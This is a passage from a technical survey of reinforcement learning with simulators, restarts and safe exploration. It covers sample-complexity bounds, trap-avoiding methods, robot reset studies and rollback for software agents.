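Two calls are enough to tell world A from world B, so the learner loses nothing in either. The simulator helps even more when outcomes are random. Suppose "go" leads to the good permanent state with probability p and to the bad one otherwise. Going is worth 99p and staying is worth 90, so the learner should go only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. In a single run, it can observe only one outcome of "go", and it must give up the safe state to do so. With a simulator, it can draw 1,000 outcomes. If p is 95%, the fraction of good outcomes will typically be within 0.7 percentage points of that, which is close enough to show that going is better.

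### The plug-in method

The most direct way to use a generative model is to estimate the environment and then plan as if the estimate were correct. Researchers call this the plug-in method:

1. For each state-action pair, request n next states from the simulator.
2. Estimate each transition probability as the fraction of the n samples that landed in that next state. Together with the rewards, these estimates define the "empirical MDP".
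3. Solve the Bellman equation for the empirical MDP and output its best policy.

The method makes nSA calls in total. Most analyses assume the rewards are known, because estimating them takes fewer samples than estimating the transitions.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the plug-in method outputs a policy whose value is at least V*(s) − ε in every state s. E3 has this guarantee only for the state in which it halts, and Fiechter's reset-based learner has it only for the start state. The plug-in method also needs no optimism, because it samples "go" as many times as "stay".

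The number of samples n needs to grow only logarithmically with S, even though the table of transition probabilities has S²A entries, S for each state and action. This is because planning requires only an accurate estimate of the average value of the next state, not of every entry in the table. With a million possible next states and 10,000 samples, at least 99% of the states get an estimated probability of zero, yet the error in the estimated average value is typically at most half a percent of the range of possible values. As *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* points out, a learner can therefore estimate values reliably with far too little data to estimate the model itself.

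### Why the error grows like (1 − γ)^(−3/2)

For a fixed policy π, write V for its true value, V̂ for its value in the empirical MDP, and P and P̂ for the true and estimated transition probabilities under π. Then

V̂ − V = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P̂ − P)V.

The last part, (P̂ − P)V, is the error in the average value of the next state. The inverse matrix adds up these one-step errors, discounted, along the path the policy follows in the empirical MDP. The discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99.

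A simple analysis uses only the fact that values lie between 0 and 100. An average of n such numbers has an error of at most about 100/√n. If every step has an error of this size, the total error is 100 times larger, or 10,000/√n, and reducing it to 1 takes 10⁸ samples per pair. In general, this argument gives an error of about 1/((1 − γ)²√n).

The simple analysis is too pessimistic because it assumes that the next state could change the learner's value by the maximum amount at every step. In the random version of "go", the outcome changes the value by 100, but only once, because both outcomes are permanent. If the value changes at every step, the typical change has to be smaller.

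A recursion makes this precise. Let W(s) be the variance of the total discounted reward from s under a fixed policy. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2012), it satisfies an equation much like the Bellman equation:

W(s) = γ² · Var[V(s′)] + γ² · Σ P(s′ | s) · W(s′).

The variance of the next state's value takes the place of the reward. Solving the recursion gives W(s) as the discounted sum of these one-step variances along the path. Since the total discounted reward lies between 0 and 100, they average only about 100 per step (a standard deviation of 10), as in the later analysis of UCBVI-γ. The typical one-step error is then 10/√n instead of 100/√n, and the total is 1,000/√n. In general, the error is about

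1/((1 − γ)^(3/2) · √n), so n ≈ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²).

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 10⁶ samples per pair, a hundred times fewer than in the simple analysis.

### From accurate values to a good policy

Small errors in estimated action values can add up to a larger loss in the policy. If every estimate is within d of the true value, the learner may choose an action up to 2d worse than the best. It may do this at every step, so its policy can lose up to 2d/(1 − γ). In Jamieson's simple analysis, this raises the number of samples per pair from about 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) to 1/((1 − γ)⁶ε²).

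Avoiding this increase is difficult because the learner uses the same samples to choose its policy and to evaluate it. An action whose sampled outcomes happen to be good looks better than it is and is more likely to be chosen. The standard inequalities for averages do not apply directly, since they require a value function fixed before the samples were drawn.

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang solved much of this problem in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019). For each state s, their proof considers a modified MDP, used only in the analysis, in which s is permanent and has a fixed value u. The values in this MDP do not depend on the samples drawn from s, so the inequalities apply. If u equals the estimated value of s, the modified MDP has the same values as the empirical one. The estimated value is not known in advance, so the proof covers a fine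 grid of values for u.

### How the rate was settled

Kearns and Singh introduced the generative model in the late 1990s. Before *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013), the best upper bound on the number of samples needed to find a good policy grew like 1/(1 − γ)⁶, and the best lower bound like 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, these differ by a factor of 10⁸. The paper's variance argument reduced the upper bound to 1/(1 − γ)³, but for policies the argument worked only when ε was very small.

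Later work mainly extended the range of ε. Sidford and colleagues reached the same rate in 2018 for ε up to 1 with a different method, which uses one large batch of samples to evaluate a reference estimate and smaller batches to estimate how much each update changes it. Agarwal and colleagues returned to the plug-in method and covered ε up to 1/√(1 − γ). Li and colleagues covered every meaningful ε in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but added small random amounts to the rewards before planning. Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that this step is unnecessary, though their result has a larger logarithmic factor.

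In November 2026, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removed the excess logarithms as well. They replace the grid of values for u with just two. Their proof expresses the error as an increasing function of u, so a bound at one point on either side of the unknown value is enough. The number of samples is then, up to a constant factor,

SA · log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

They also proved that no method can do better if it decides beforehand how many samples to draw from each pair, as the plug-in method does. A method that chooses each sample based on earlier results might need fewer samples by a logarithmic factor, because the best lower bound for such methods has log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had claimed the stronger lower bound for these methods too, but Zurek and Chen found gaps in that proof.

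| Result | Year | Largest ε covered | With S = 100, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues | 2013 | 1/√((1−γ)S) | 0.3 |
| Sidford and colleagues | 2018 | 1 | 1 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2019 | 1/√(1−γ) | 3.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 2020 | 1/(1−γ) | 10 |
| Zurek and Chen | 2026 | 1/(1−γ) | 10 |

In the environments Zurek and Chen use for their lower bound, every state except one gives a reward of 1. Each action in those states either keeps the learner in place or moves it permanently to the remaining state, where the reward is 0. In one version with γ = 0.9, most actions keep the learner in place with probability 90%, one action in each state does so with probability 90.5%, and a single action in the whole environment does so with probability 91%. The method has to find that action, and telling 90% from 91% takes on the order of a thousand samples.

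A simulator can supply samples from any chosen state. A learner in a single run would fall into the trap after about ten steps, with about ten samples, all from the same state. The hard environments for online learning were designed without traps so that the learner would keep facing the same choices.

### The numbers for one problem

Take a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, so that values lie between 0 and 10. The learner should find a policy within ε = 1 of optimal from every state, with a failure probability of δ = 0.05.

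Without the constant, the formula gives log(400/0.05) · 1,000, or about 9,000 samples for each of the 400 pairs. Zurek and Chen's theorem, with its constants, requires

n = 37² · log(16SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

which is about 16 million samples per pair. For comparison, Jamieson's simple analysis also comes with explicit constants:

| Calculation | Samples per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Settled rate, without constants | 9,000 | 3.6 million |
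| Zurek and Chen, with constants | 16 million | 6.4 billion |
| Jamieson's simple bound, values only | 157,000 | 63 million |
| Jamieson's simple bound, policy | 63 million | 25 billion |

The constants raise the total by a factor of about 1,800. At a million simulated steps per second, 6.4 billion samples would take just under two hours, so achieving the guarantee is practical for a problem of this size if the simulator is fast.

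For estimating values alone, the simple bound is about a hundred times lower here, even though it grows faster as γ approaches 1. The newer bound is lower only when 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about 830. For finding a policy, the newer bound is already four times lower at γ = 0.9.

The constants also leave a large gap between the upper and lower bounds. For this γ, the lower bound applies only to accuracies finer than about 0.19. At an accuracy of 0.1, it shows that at least 4,000 samples are necessary, while the upper bound guarantees that 640 billion are enough. The theory establishes how the number of samples grows with each quantity, but it is a poor guide to how many a particular problem will take.

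### A similar formula for exploration

Lattimore and Hutter's lower bound for exploration, SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³), has almost the same form as the bound for generative models, but it applies to the number of mistakes a learner makes during a run rather than the number of samples it requests before it delivers a policy. Zurek and Chen describe exploration as "a related but different setting".

In world A, a learner that goes immediately makes one mistake and ends up in the trap. A learner that queries the simulator first uses two samples, makes no mistakes, and is still in the safe state with the best policy. Comparing the first learner's one mistake with the second learner's two samples would rank the trapped learner higher.

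Anything a learner can find out in a single run, it can also find out with one simulator call per step, because the simulator can play out the run from start to finish. The reverse fails in the trap-filled environments of the lower bound, where a learner can easily draw a thousand samples of one action from a simulator but would find it practically impossible to collect them in one run.

### Average reward when there are traps

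For the long-run average reward, a simulator makes learning possible in every finite MDP, even one that is not weakly communicating. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) gave the first bound on how many samples this takes.

In weakly communicating environments, the number of samples needed depends on the span H of the optimal bias, which also appears in the regret bounds for connected environments. When there are traps, H alone does not determine how many samples are needed. In an example from Zurek and Chen, the learner chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state that gives 0.5 forever. The second gives a reward of 1 and usually keeps the learner where it is, but with probability 1/T it leads to a permanent state with a reward of 0. The first action is better in the long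 run, and H is zero.

Suppose T is 10,000 and the learner draws 1,000 samples of the second action. With a probability of about 90%, none reaches the trap. In the empirical MDP, that action then yields a reward of 1 forever, so the learner picks it, although its true long-run average reward is zero. Visiting the trap in simulation is harmless, but the learner still has to draw enough samples to discover it.

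To account for this, Zurek and Chen introduced the transient-time parameter B. Some states are transient under a policy, meaning that the policy eventually leaves them for good. B is the longest expected time that any deterministic policy spends in such states before it settles somewhere permanently. In the example, B equals T. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the best average reward from every state is about

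SA(B + H)/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, and they proved that no method can improve on this in general.

Worlds A and B are easy by this measure. A deterministic policy either stays forever or leaves after one step, so the parameter B is 1 and H is at most 1. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 200 samples per pair before constants and logarithms. Yet no online learner can guarantee sublinear regret in these same environments.

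The method solves a discounted problem with γ close enough to 1, and choosing that γ requires knowing an upper bound on B + H. With γ = 0.99 in the example, the risky action has a value of 99 and the safe one 50, so a discounted learner would choose the risky action however much it simulated.

Using the parameter B also improves the discounted bound in many environments. If B + H is below 1/(1 − γ), about SA(B + H)/((1 − γ)²ε²) samples are enough. This is consistent with the general lower bound because the environments used to prove that bound change with γ so that B is always about 1/(1 − γ).

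### Real steps with occasional free samples

A learner might also act in the real environment and occasionally call a generative model. In *A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way* (Ambainis, Doriguello and Lim, 2025), the learner alternates between online phases, in which it takes real steps and accumulates regret, and offline phases, in which it calls the model without adding to its regret. After an online phase of τ steps, it may make about τ^β calls, where the "budget" β is fixed in advance.

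Their algorithm computes a near-optimal policy in each offline phase and follows it in the next online phase, doubling the length of the phases each time. It needs no uncertainty bonuses. With β = 1, the learner gets about as many free samples as it takes real steps, and its discounted regret is at most about √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5. UCBVI-γ achieves the same rate without free samples, but its bound has extra terms, absent here, that cause a long initial period. With β = 1.5, the regret grows like T^(1/4), and from β = 2 it grows logarithmically.

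With a quantum simulator, β = 1 is enough for regret that grows only with powers of log T. Ambainis and colleagues argue that earlier quantum algorithms with such low regret also relied on free samples, though their descriptions did not make this clear.

The regret here still compares the learner with the best policy from the states it visits, so it leaves out the loss from being trapped. The free samples reduce the risk of entering a trap, but mostly later in the run. With β = 1, the bound on the policy's error after τ steps is about √(SA/((1 − γ)³τ)). This is below the maximum possible loss only when τ exceeds SA/(1 − γ), or 400 steps for two states and two actions at γ = 0.99. A few calls would be enough in worlds A and B, but in a noisier environment the learner might enter a trap during those early steps and learn the right choice only after it can no longer return to the state where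 it had to choose.

Drawing the samples before the first real step would solve this problem, so for avoiding traps, the timing of the samples matters at least as much as their number. Ambainis and colleagues' budget rules out sampling first by design, because the learner receives free samples only after taking real actions. They note that without such a limit, the learner could make its regret as small as it liked.

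### What the simulator has to get right

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* calls the generative model idealized and a substantial simplification of practice, although simulators exist for driving, robotics and games. All the guarantees above concern the simulated environment. Drawing more samples brings the learner closer to the best policy for that environment, even if the real one is different. If the simulator models world B when the real world is A, the learner will go, losing 90, however many samples it draws.

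Small errors in the simulator can matter too. Suppose "stay" really has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of dropping the learner into a trap, and the simulator leaves this out. A third action, "wait", gives a reward of 0.85 with no risk. In the simulator, staying is worth 90 and waiting is worth 85, so the learner stays. The true value of staying is about 82. Over a million steps, the learner earns about 900 units on average before it falls into the trap, while waiting would have earned 850,000.

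Jamieson's analysis indicates how accurate a simulator has to be in the worst case. If the errors in the next-state probabilities for each state–action pair add up to at most (1 − γ)²ε, the simulated value of every policy is within ε of its true value. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that limit is 0.0001. Few models of physical systems are that accurate, especially for rare accidents, where there is little data.

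One response is to plan for the worst environment within some distance of the simulated one. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) works out how many samples this takes when the objective is average reward. It lets each state-action pair's transition probabilities differ from the simulator's by up to a set tolerance. Someone still has to choose the tolerance, and the paper leaves learning without a simulator to future work.

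The bounds also count all samples equally, whatever harm they do. This is reasonable for a computer program, but not if the "simulator" is a set of real robots that engineers place in whatever state the learner requests. In world A, engineers would then lose a robot with each sample of "go", and the formula requires thousands of samples of every action. The guarantee covers only the final policy, not the reward that the robots earn or lose during sampling.

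A generative model also has to be able to sample from any state, including states nobody knows how to reach. The plug-in method samples every state equally, so it could not handle a problem like Ji and Li's 5-by-5 tic-tac-toe. Simulators that can return the learner only to states it has already visited, or to a fixed set of starting points, are weaker but often easier to build.

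## Partial restarts: saved states, restart distributions and learned returns

A video game can save its current state and reload it later, even if the player can't start from an arbitrary position. A physical robot usually can't do either, but a person can put it back in place, or it can learn to get back by itself. Each of these arrangements lets the learner escape some traps but not others.

### Saved states

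A local simulator can return the learner to any state it has already visited. In worlds A and B, the learner can try "go" in the simulator and then reload the safe state. Unlike a full generative model, a local simulator provides no data on a state until the learner has reached it through its own actions.

Suppose a lock has 30 steps, with two actions at each. Only one sequence of actions opens it and earns a reward, and any wrong action leads to a dead end for the rest of the attempt. A learner that starts over and guesses at random each time needs about a billion attempts on average. If it can save its state after every right action and recognize a dead end, it needs at most two tries per step, or 60 in total.

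Go-Explore, a program introduced by Ecoffet and colleagues in 2019, uses saved states to return to points in a game that it has already reached and explore from there. It achieved the best results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires systematic exploration. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) reports that programs trained without saved states had still not matched those results by 2024. Those programs could restart each game from the beginning, so saved states gave Go-Explore an advantage that ordinary episodes did not.

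Mhammedi and colleagues also explain why saved states help in environments so large that the learner almost never sees the same state twice. Their learner starts with a set of candidate value functions and discards those that don't satisfy the Bellman equation. A single visit to a state is a poor test of a candidate, because the sampled next state may be unusually good or bad. With a local simulator, the learner can return to the state, repeat an action many times, and average the results.

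Their algorithm, SimGolf, follows the most optimistic remaining candidate for an episode, tests all the candidates on the states it visited, and repeats the process. To find a policy within ε of the best from the start, it needs about

H⁵C² · log(N/δ)/ε⁴

samples, where H is the length of an episode, N is the number of candidates and δ is the failure probability. C measures how widely the policies spread out. It is small if one fixed distribution covers everything that any policy is likely to visit. The number of states does not appear in the formula. With H = 10, C = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹¹ before the logarithm.

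The only other requirement is that the set of candidates contains the true optimal value function. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that ordinary episodes would not be enough under the same conditions. SimGolf takes too much computation to be practical, so they provide a second algorithm that runs efficiently under stronger assumptions.

Saved states protect the learner during training, but the final policy has to work without the simulator. It can still enter a trap that the learner never found or that the simulator doesn't include.

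### Restarts from a fixed distribution

A restart distribution μ may start some attempts in states that the learner would rarely reach by itself, though the learner can't choose where to begin. Kakade and Langford based conservative policy iteration on this idea in 2002. Policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP), a related method, is easier to follow. Starting from states drawn from μ, it first learns what to do on the last step, then on the second-to-last step, and so on. If μ covers the right path through the lock, PSDP never has to guess more than one action at a time.

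If μ covers only the start and the last ten steps, the learner has to get the first 20 actions right before it reaches a state that μ covers again. Guessing at random would take about a million attempts. The guarantee for PSDP accounts for this with the ratio of how often any available policy visits a state to how often μ produces that state. In world A, if half of all restarts lead to the safe state, this ratio is 2, because a learner that always stays is there 100% of the time. If every restart leads to the trap, the ratio is infinite and restarting is useless.

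PSDP also needs a set of policies that is "complete", meaning that for every policy in the set, the set also contains the best one-step improvement on it. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens without these conditions. In agnostic learning, the learner has to find the best policy in a given set, which may not contain the optimal one. Their main results are as follows:

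| Access to the environment | Set of policies | Samples needed as episodes get longer |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model or local simulator | complete | exponential |
| Good restart distribution | complete | polynomial |
| Good restart distribution | any | exponential |
| Good restart distribution and local simulator | any | polynomial in "Block MDPs" |

The exponential results are worst cases and apply to deterministic algorithms that have to return a policy from the set. For the first row, Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a lock whose states look different on every visit. The learner can still go back, but it can't tell whether it has already taken a wrong action. Sampling random states from a generative model doesn't help either, because nearly all of them are dead ends. The SimGolf result is consistent with this because its learner has a list of value functions that includes the right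 one, and for this lock the logarithm of such a list's length would have to grow exponentially.

In the lock for the third row, μ includes decoy states that the learner can never reach from the real start. The right sequence of actions earns 1 from a good state and 0 from a decoy, and the other restarts lead to states where the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every fixed sequence of actions therefore earns 1/2 on average, so these averages contain no information about which sequence is right.

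A local simulator solves this problem because it lets the learner return to a particular state near the end, find out what each action earns there, and work backwards. The proof covers Block MDPs, in which a small number of hidden states produce all the observations and each observation comes from only one hidden state. It also requires μ to satisfy a stricter coverage condition.

### Paying for a way out

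In a stochastic shortest-path problem, every action has a cost and the learner tries to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. An attempt ends only at the goal, so a learner that can't find its way there may spend a very long time in a single attempt.

Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, proved that without a generative model, no algorithm can efficiently identify a near-optimal policy in all such problems. In the worst case, the number of samples is at least about

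A^min(B, S−3)/ε,

where B is the expected cost of the best policy from the worst state. With 10 actions, 23 states, B = 20 and ε = 0.01, this is 10²² samples.

The proof uses a group of N states that the learner enters with probability ε/A^N. A policy chosen without data on these states could incur a cost of about A^N before leaving them, which adds about ε to its expected cost. So the learner can't ignore these states, but it needs about A^N/ε attempts to reach them even once.

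The problem becomes tractable if every state has an action that leads straight to the goal for a fixed cost J. No region can then cost more than J, so the learner can ignore any region that it enters with a probability well below ε/J. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about

B³SA/(c·ε²) + BJ⁴S²A²/(c³·ε)

samples, up to logarithmic factors, where c is the smallest cost of any action and has to be above zero. In the same example, with J = 100 and a cost of 1 for every ordinary action, this is about 10¹⁶ samples, a million times fewer than before. Nearly all of them come from the second term, which may not be the best possible.

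An ordinary optimistic learner would never choose the exit, because some poorly known route always looks better. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues forces the learner to take the exit whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state reaches a power of two, and also when an attempt goes on for too long.

Chen and colleagues expect similar results for an action that returns the learner to the start. If the learner in world A could return to the safe state by giving up J units, trying "go" once would lose about J + 2 units in total instead of 0.9 on every remaining step. Such an action removes every trap, but requiring it is demanding because it has to work in every state. For a robot that can destroy itself, J has to include the price of a new robot.

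### Learning to return

A robot can also learn its own way back. In the method of Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, it trains two policies. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return the robot to a starting state:

1. Before each action of the forward policy, the robot checks how highly the reset policy values that action. If a successful return earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is an estimate of the probability of getting back.
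2. If the value is below a threshold, the robot does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over.
3. If the reset policy fails a set number of times, the robot asks for a "hard" reset, which in practice usually means help from a person.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulated pushing task, the method used half as many hard resets as ordinary episodic training and eventually earned as much reward. For a simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many.

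The reset policy was useful even in a task without traps, where the robot had to catch a ball in a cup. An agent with no resets of any kind earned full reward by keeping the ball in the cup once it was there, so it got little practice at catching. It never learned to catch the ball from below.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the reset policy may fail to recognize a dangerous state early in training. In worlds A and B, for example, the robot's first estimate of its chance of returning after "go" is only a guess. If the guess is low, the robot avoids the trap in world A but also stays out of the better state in world B.

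*Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (Nguyen and Cheng, 2023) proves the first guarantee that bounds both regret and the number of resets. In its setting, each episode begins where the previous one ended, unless the agent has entered a state that requires outside help. The paper turns the problem into a game between two algorithms, where one improves the policy and the other adjusts a penalty for needing resets. If both algorithms have sublinear regret in this game, the agent's regret and number of resets are also sublinear.

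For small problems, both bounds are about √(S³A³H⁴K) after K episodes of H steps. Since an episode can have at most one reset, the bound on resets is informative only when K exceeds S³A³H⁴. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, that means more than 80 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Like discounted regret, this regret compares policies from the states where the learner's own episodes begin. The agent still can't "hide" in a bad absorbing state, as Nguyen and Cheng put it, because every such state counts as requiring a reset. The guarantee therefore assumes that someone will notice the trap and get the agent out. It also assumes that every episode begins in a state from which some policy can avoid further resets. Nguyen and Cheng show that assuming this only for the first episode is not enough.

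### How often robots still need help

Some recent systems don't train a separate reset policy. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm chose its next task from those the current scene allowed. The eight tasks formed four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer. In a representative run of six hours and 456 attempts, a person had to step in 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. In 21 of these cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it could not separate objects, and in two an object was out of reach. Over five runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%.

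Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, tested a rule that, like the one in *Leave no Trace*, calls for help after a fixed number of failures. Their low-cost arm moved a cube into a tray and back, using policies that no longer changed. With a limit of two failures in a row, it called for help twice as often per success as it did without a limit, and the limit saved no robot time. Failures did not come in clusters, so trying again was usually worthwhile. Most of the extra human time was spent on cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach. The test lasted only 51 minutes, so it provides little evidence about rarer accidents.

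The clearest evidence on resets comes from Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, who trained two robot models in simulation. Both models were already able to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Each task lasted 80 steps, and the scene carried over from one task to the next until a reset:

| Scene reset every | Success rate, OpenVLA | Success rate, SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
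| 80 steps | 65% | 65% |
| 320 steps | 37% | 25% |
| 2,560 steps | 0% | 2% |

Part of the problem was the arm's position, which the robot can correct without help. When the arm returned to its usual position before each task, SpatialVLA reached 14% success even at the longest interval. The remaining problem was that objects gradually moved out of reach. When Wu and colleagues also reset the scene whenever an object had left the table or the robot's workspace, success rose to 64%.

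Training the robot to put objects back did no better than resetting at fixed intervals. Wu and colleagues explain that putting an object back is as hard to learn as the original task, and that the robot can get stuck while practising it. Resetting only the unrecoverable scenes was still best when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets. In these experiments, recognizing a trap and getting outside help worked much better than learning to return. But the traps were easy to recognize, since a short script could check where the objects were.

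In *ENPIRE* (2026), a software agent resets real robots through a series of programmed movements. The agent can also place a robot directly at the start of the hardest part of a task, much like drawing its starting state from a well-chosen restart distribution.

### Restarts in text generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token, and the next state is certain. Training can therefore restart from an earlier state by feeding the saved text back into the model. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses a setting in which the learner can try several answers to the same prompt and receive a reward for each.

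Restarting from a partial answer can help even more. If the right answer has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/2, it writes the whole answer about once in 10¹⁵ tries. Foster and colleagues prove that the amount of sampling has to grow with this number, up to a limit that depends on how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model. Under additional assumptions, exploring one token at a time makes the amount of sampling depend instead on the probability of each token, which is 1/2 here. As with the lock, the learner must be able to judge whether a partial answer is promising.

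A bad opening can ruin an answer because a language model can't delete what it has written. The next attempt can start from before the mistake, though, so text alone contains no permanent traps. If the output includes commands to other systems, there can be permanent traps, because restarting the text may not undo what the commands did.

### What rollback can restore for software agents

Software agents based on language models can edit files, send messages and make purchases. Many systems save checkpoints so that an agent can go back after a mistake. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a checkpoint contains the text the agent is working from and the files in its workspace. Restoring it deletes any files the abandoned attempt created and reverts those it changed, but cannot undo actions outside the workspace, such as sending an email.

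Returning to an earlier state helps an agent only if it remembers why it went back. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's working text and environment together, but keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts. A learner with a local simulator also keeps its data when it reloads a state.

Changes on other computers are harder to undo. *Planarian* (2026) argues that rollback has to cover remote systems as well as local files. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Planarian records a compensating action for each remote change and carries it out if the agent goes back. Cancelling an order would be an example. A compensating action may carry a penalty, as some exits from a state do, and it works only if the outside service allows it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares several recovery systems and concludes that none removes the need to deal with effects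 that have already reached outside services.

Restoring a checkpoint can cause a new mistake. An agent restored to a point before it made a payment may pay again. Some services detect duplicates by looking for repeated requests, but *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents issue different requests after a restore, so the duplicates get through. The paper proposes checking new requests against a record of irreversible actions, but its experiments do not test this defence.

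The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that few systems can undo an outside effect such as a payment or deletion. It also notes that two common agent tests, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether the agent could trace and undo a wrong one.

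## Keeping out of traps: prior knowledge, safe exploration and asking for help

The learner has to decide whether to take an irreversible action, such as making a non-refundable payment, before it has any data on that action. To avoid a permanent mistake, it needs information from outside its own experience, which its designers can supply beforehand or someone can supply during the run.

### Acting on a prior belief

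In the running example, a learner that maximizes its expected discounted reward goes only if it gives world B a probability above 10/11, or about 91%. For a general discount factor γ, the threshold is 0.9/γ, which falls towards 90% as γ approaches 1. Below γ = 0.9, going isn't worthwhile even in world B.

Staying gives a learner no evidence about "go", so a learner that starts at 90% stays forever, even in world B. One that starts at 92% chooses "go" on its first step.

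The threshold accounts for the risk of getting stuck but doesn't remove it. If 1,000 learners each give world B a probability of 95%, all of them go. If that probability is accurate, about 950 gain 9 units each and about 50 lose 90 each, for an average gain of about 4. That is a good result for someone who owns all 1,000 robots and cares only about the total, but about 50 of the robots are stuck for good. If the 95% was wrong and every robot is in world A, all 1,000 are stuck.

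### Exploring only where return is likely

A designer can also rule out policies that are too likely to leave the learner stranded. Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* defines a policy as δ-safe if a learner recalled at a random time could return to its home state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about the environment, so the learner needs a prior belief about which moves are possible. The learner picks the δ-safe policy that explores most, and it needs no restarts.

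Marking some states as forbidden would not give the same protection, because safety depends on the whole policy. A slightly risky passage may be acceptable to cross once but almost certainly fatal after a hundred crossings. Knowing that a way back exists is also not enough if the learner doesn't know which of two routes it is.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly:

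1. The learner averages its beliefs into a single model and adds a penalty wherever it is unsure what a move does.
2. In this model, it computes the best return policy. The penalty ensures that the result never overstates the chance of getting back.
3. It computes the exploration policy that promises the most information while keeping that chance above δ.
4. It takes one step, updates its beliefs and plans again, with its new state as home.

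The penalty matters because averaging can hide a trap. If an exit is equally likely to be always open or always blocked, it opens half the time in the averaged model. In that model, a learner that kept trying the exit would be sure to get out eventually, but in reality it has a 50% chance of being stuck.

In a simulation of a Mars rover exploring an area of 2 km by 1 km, the rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, which made craters into traps. It could measure the height of the ground from a distance. Over 15,000 steps, Moldovan and Abbeel recorded how much each explorer reduced its uncertainty about the terrain:

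| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted explorer learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A version that used the averaged model without the penalty did as badly, even with a required chance of 98%. When the required chance was 100%, safe exploration was no longer possible. The required chance applies to each new plan, not to the whole mission, so small risks can add up over 15,000 steps.

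The rover could explore safely because it could see a crater without driving into it. In worlds A and B, the learner cannot see where "go" leads without trying it. If its beliefs are right, it does know that "go" has no way back. If the rule requires a 100% chance of being able to return, the learner therefore never goes in either world, because the rule excludes irreversible improvements as well as irreversible disasters.

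Being able to return isn't enough for safety either. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested explorers at the same Martian coordinates, in a 120 by 70 metre area. One explorer avoided slopes it predicted were unsafe but didn't check whether it could get back, and soon reached a place with no safe path onwards. Another checked only that it could return, and its model counted every state as reachable, including the dangerous ones. The method that checked both conditions explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

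*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) starts from a set of actions known to be safe, within which the learner can move freely. The learner adds a new action to this set only after proving that it can reach the action and return without leaving what it already knows to be safe. To prove this without trying the action, it needs evidence from similar actions elsewhere.

### Known constraints and known safe policies

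In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the learner has to maximize reward while keeping its expected discounted cost below a budget. Unlike a returnability rule, this constraint allows an irreversible move the learner knows is harmless.

The guarantees depend on what the learner knows at the start. According to Plaut and colleagues, some methods assume the learner knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. Others assume it knows one fully safe policy, and these also reset the learner periodically.

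*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method of the second kind. The learner starts with a cautious policy obtained from earlier data or a simulator. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the learner switches to the cautious policy instead. It tries riskier plans only in a learned model, where a simulated run ends as soon as it would trigger this switch.

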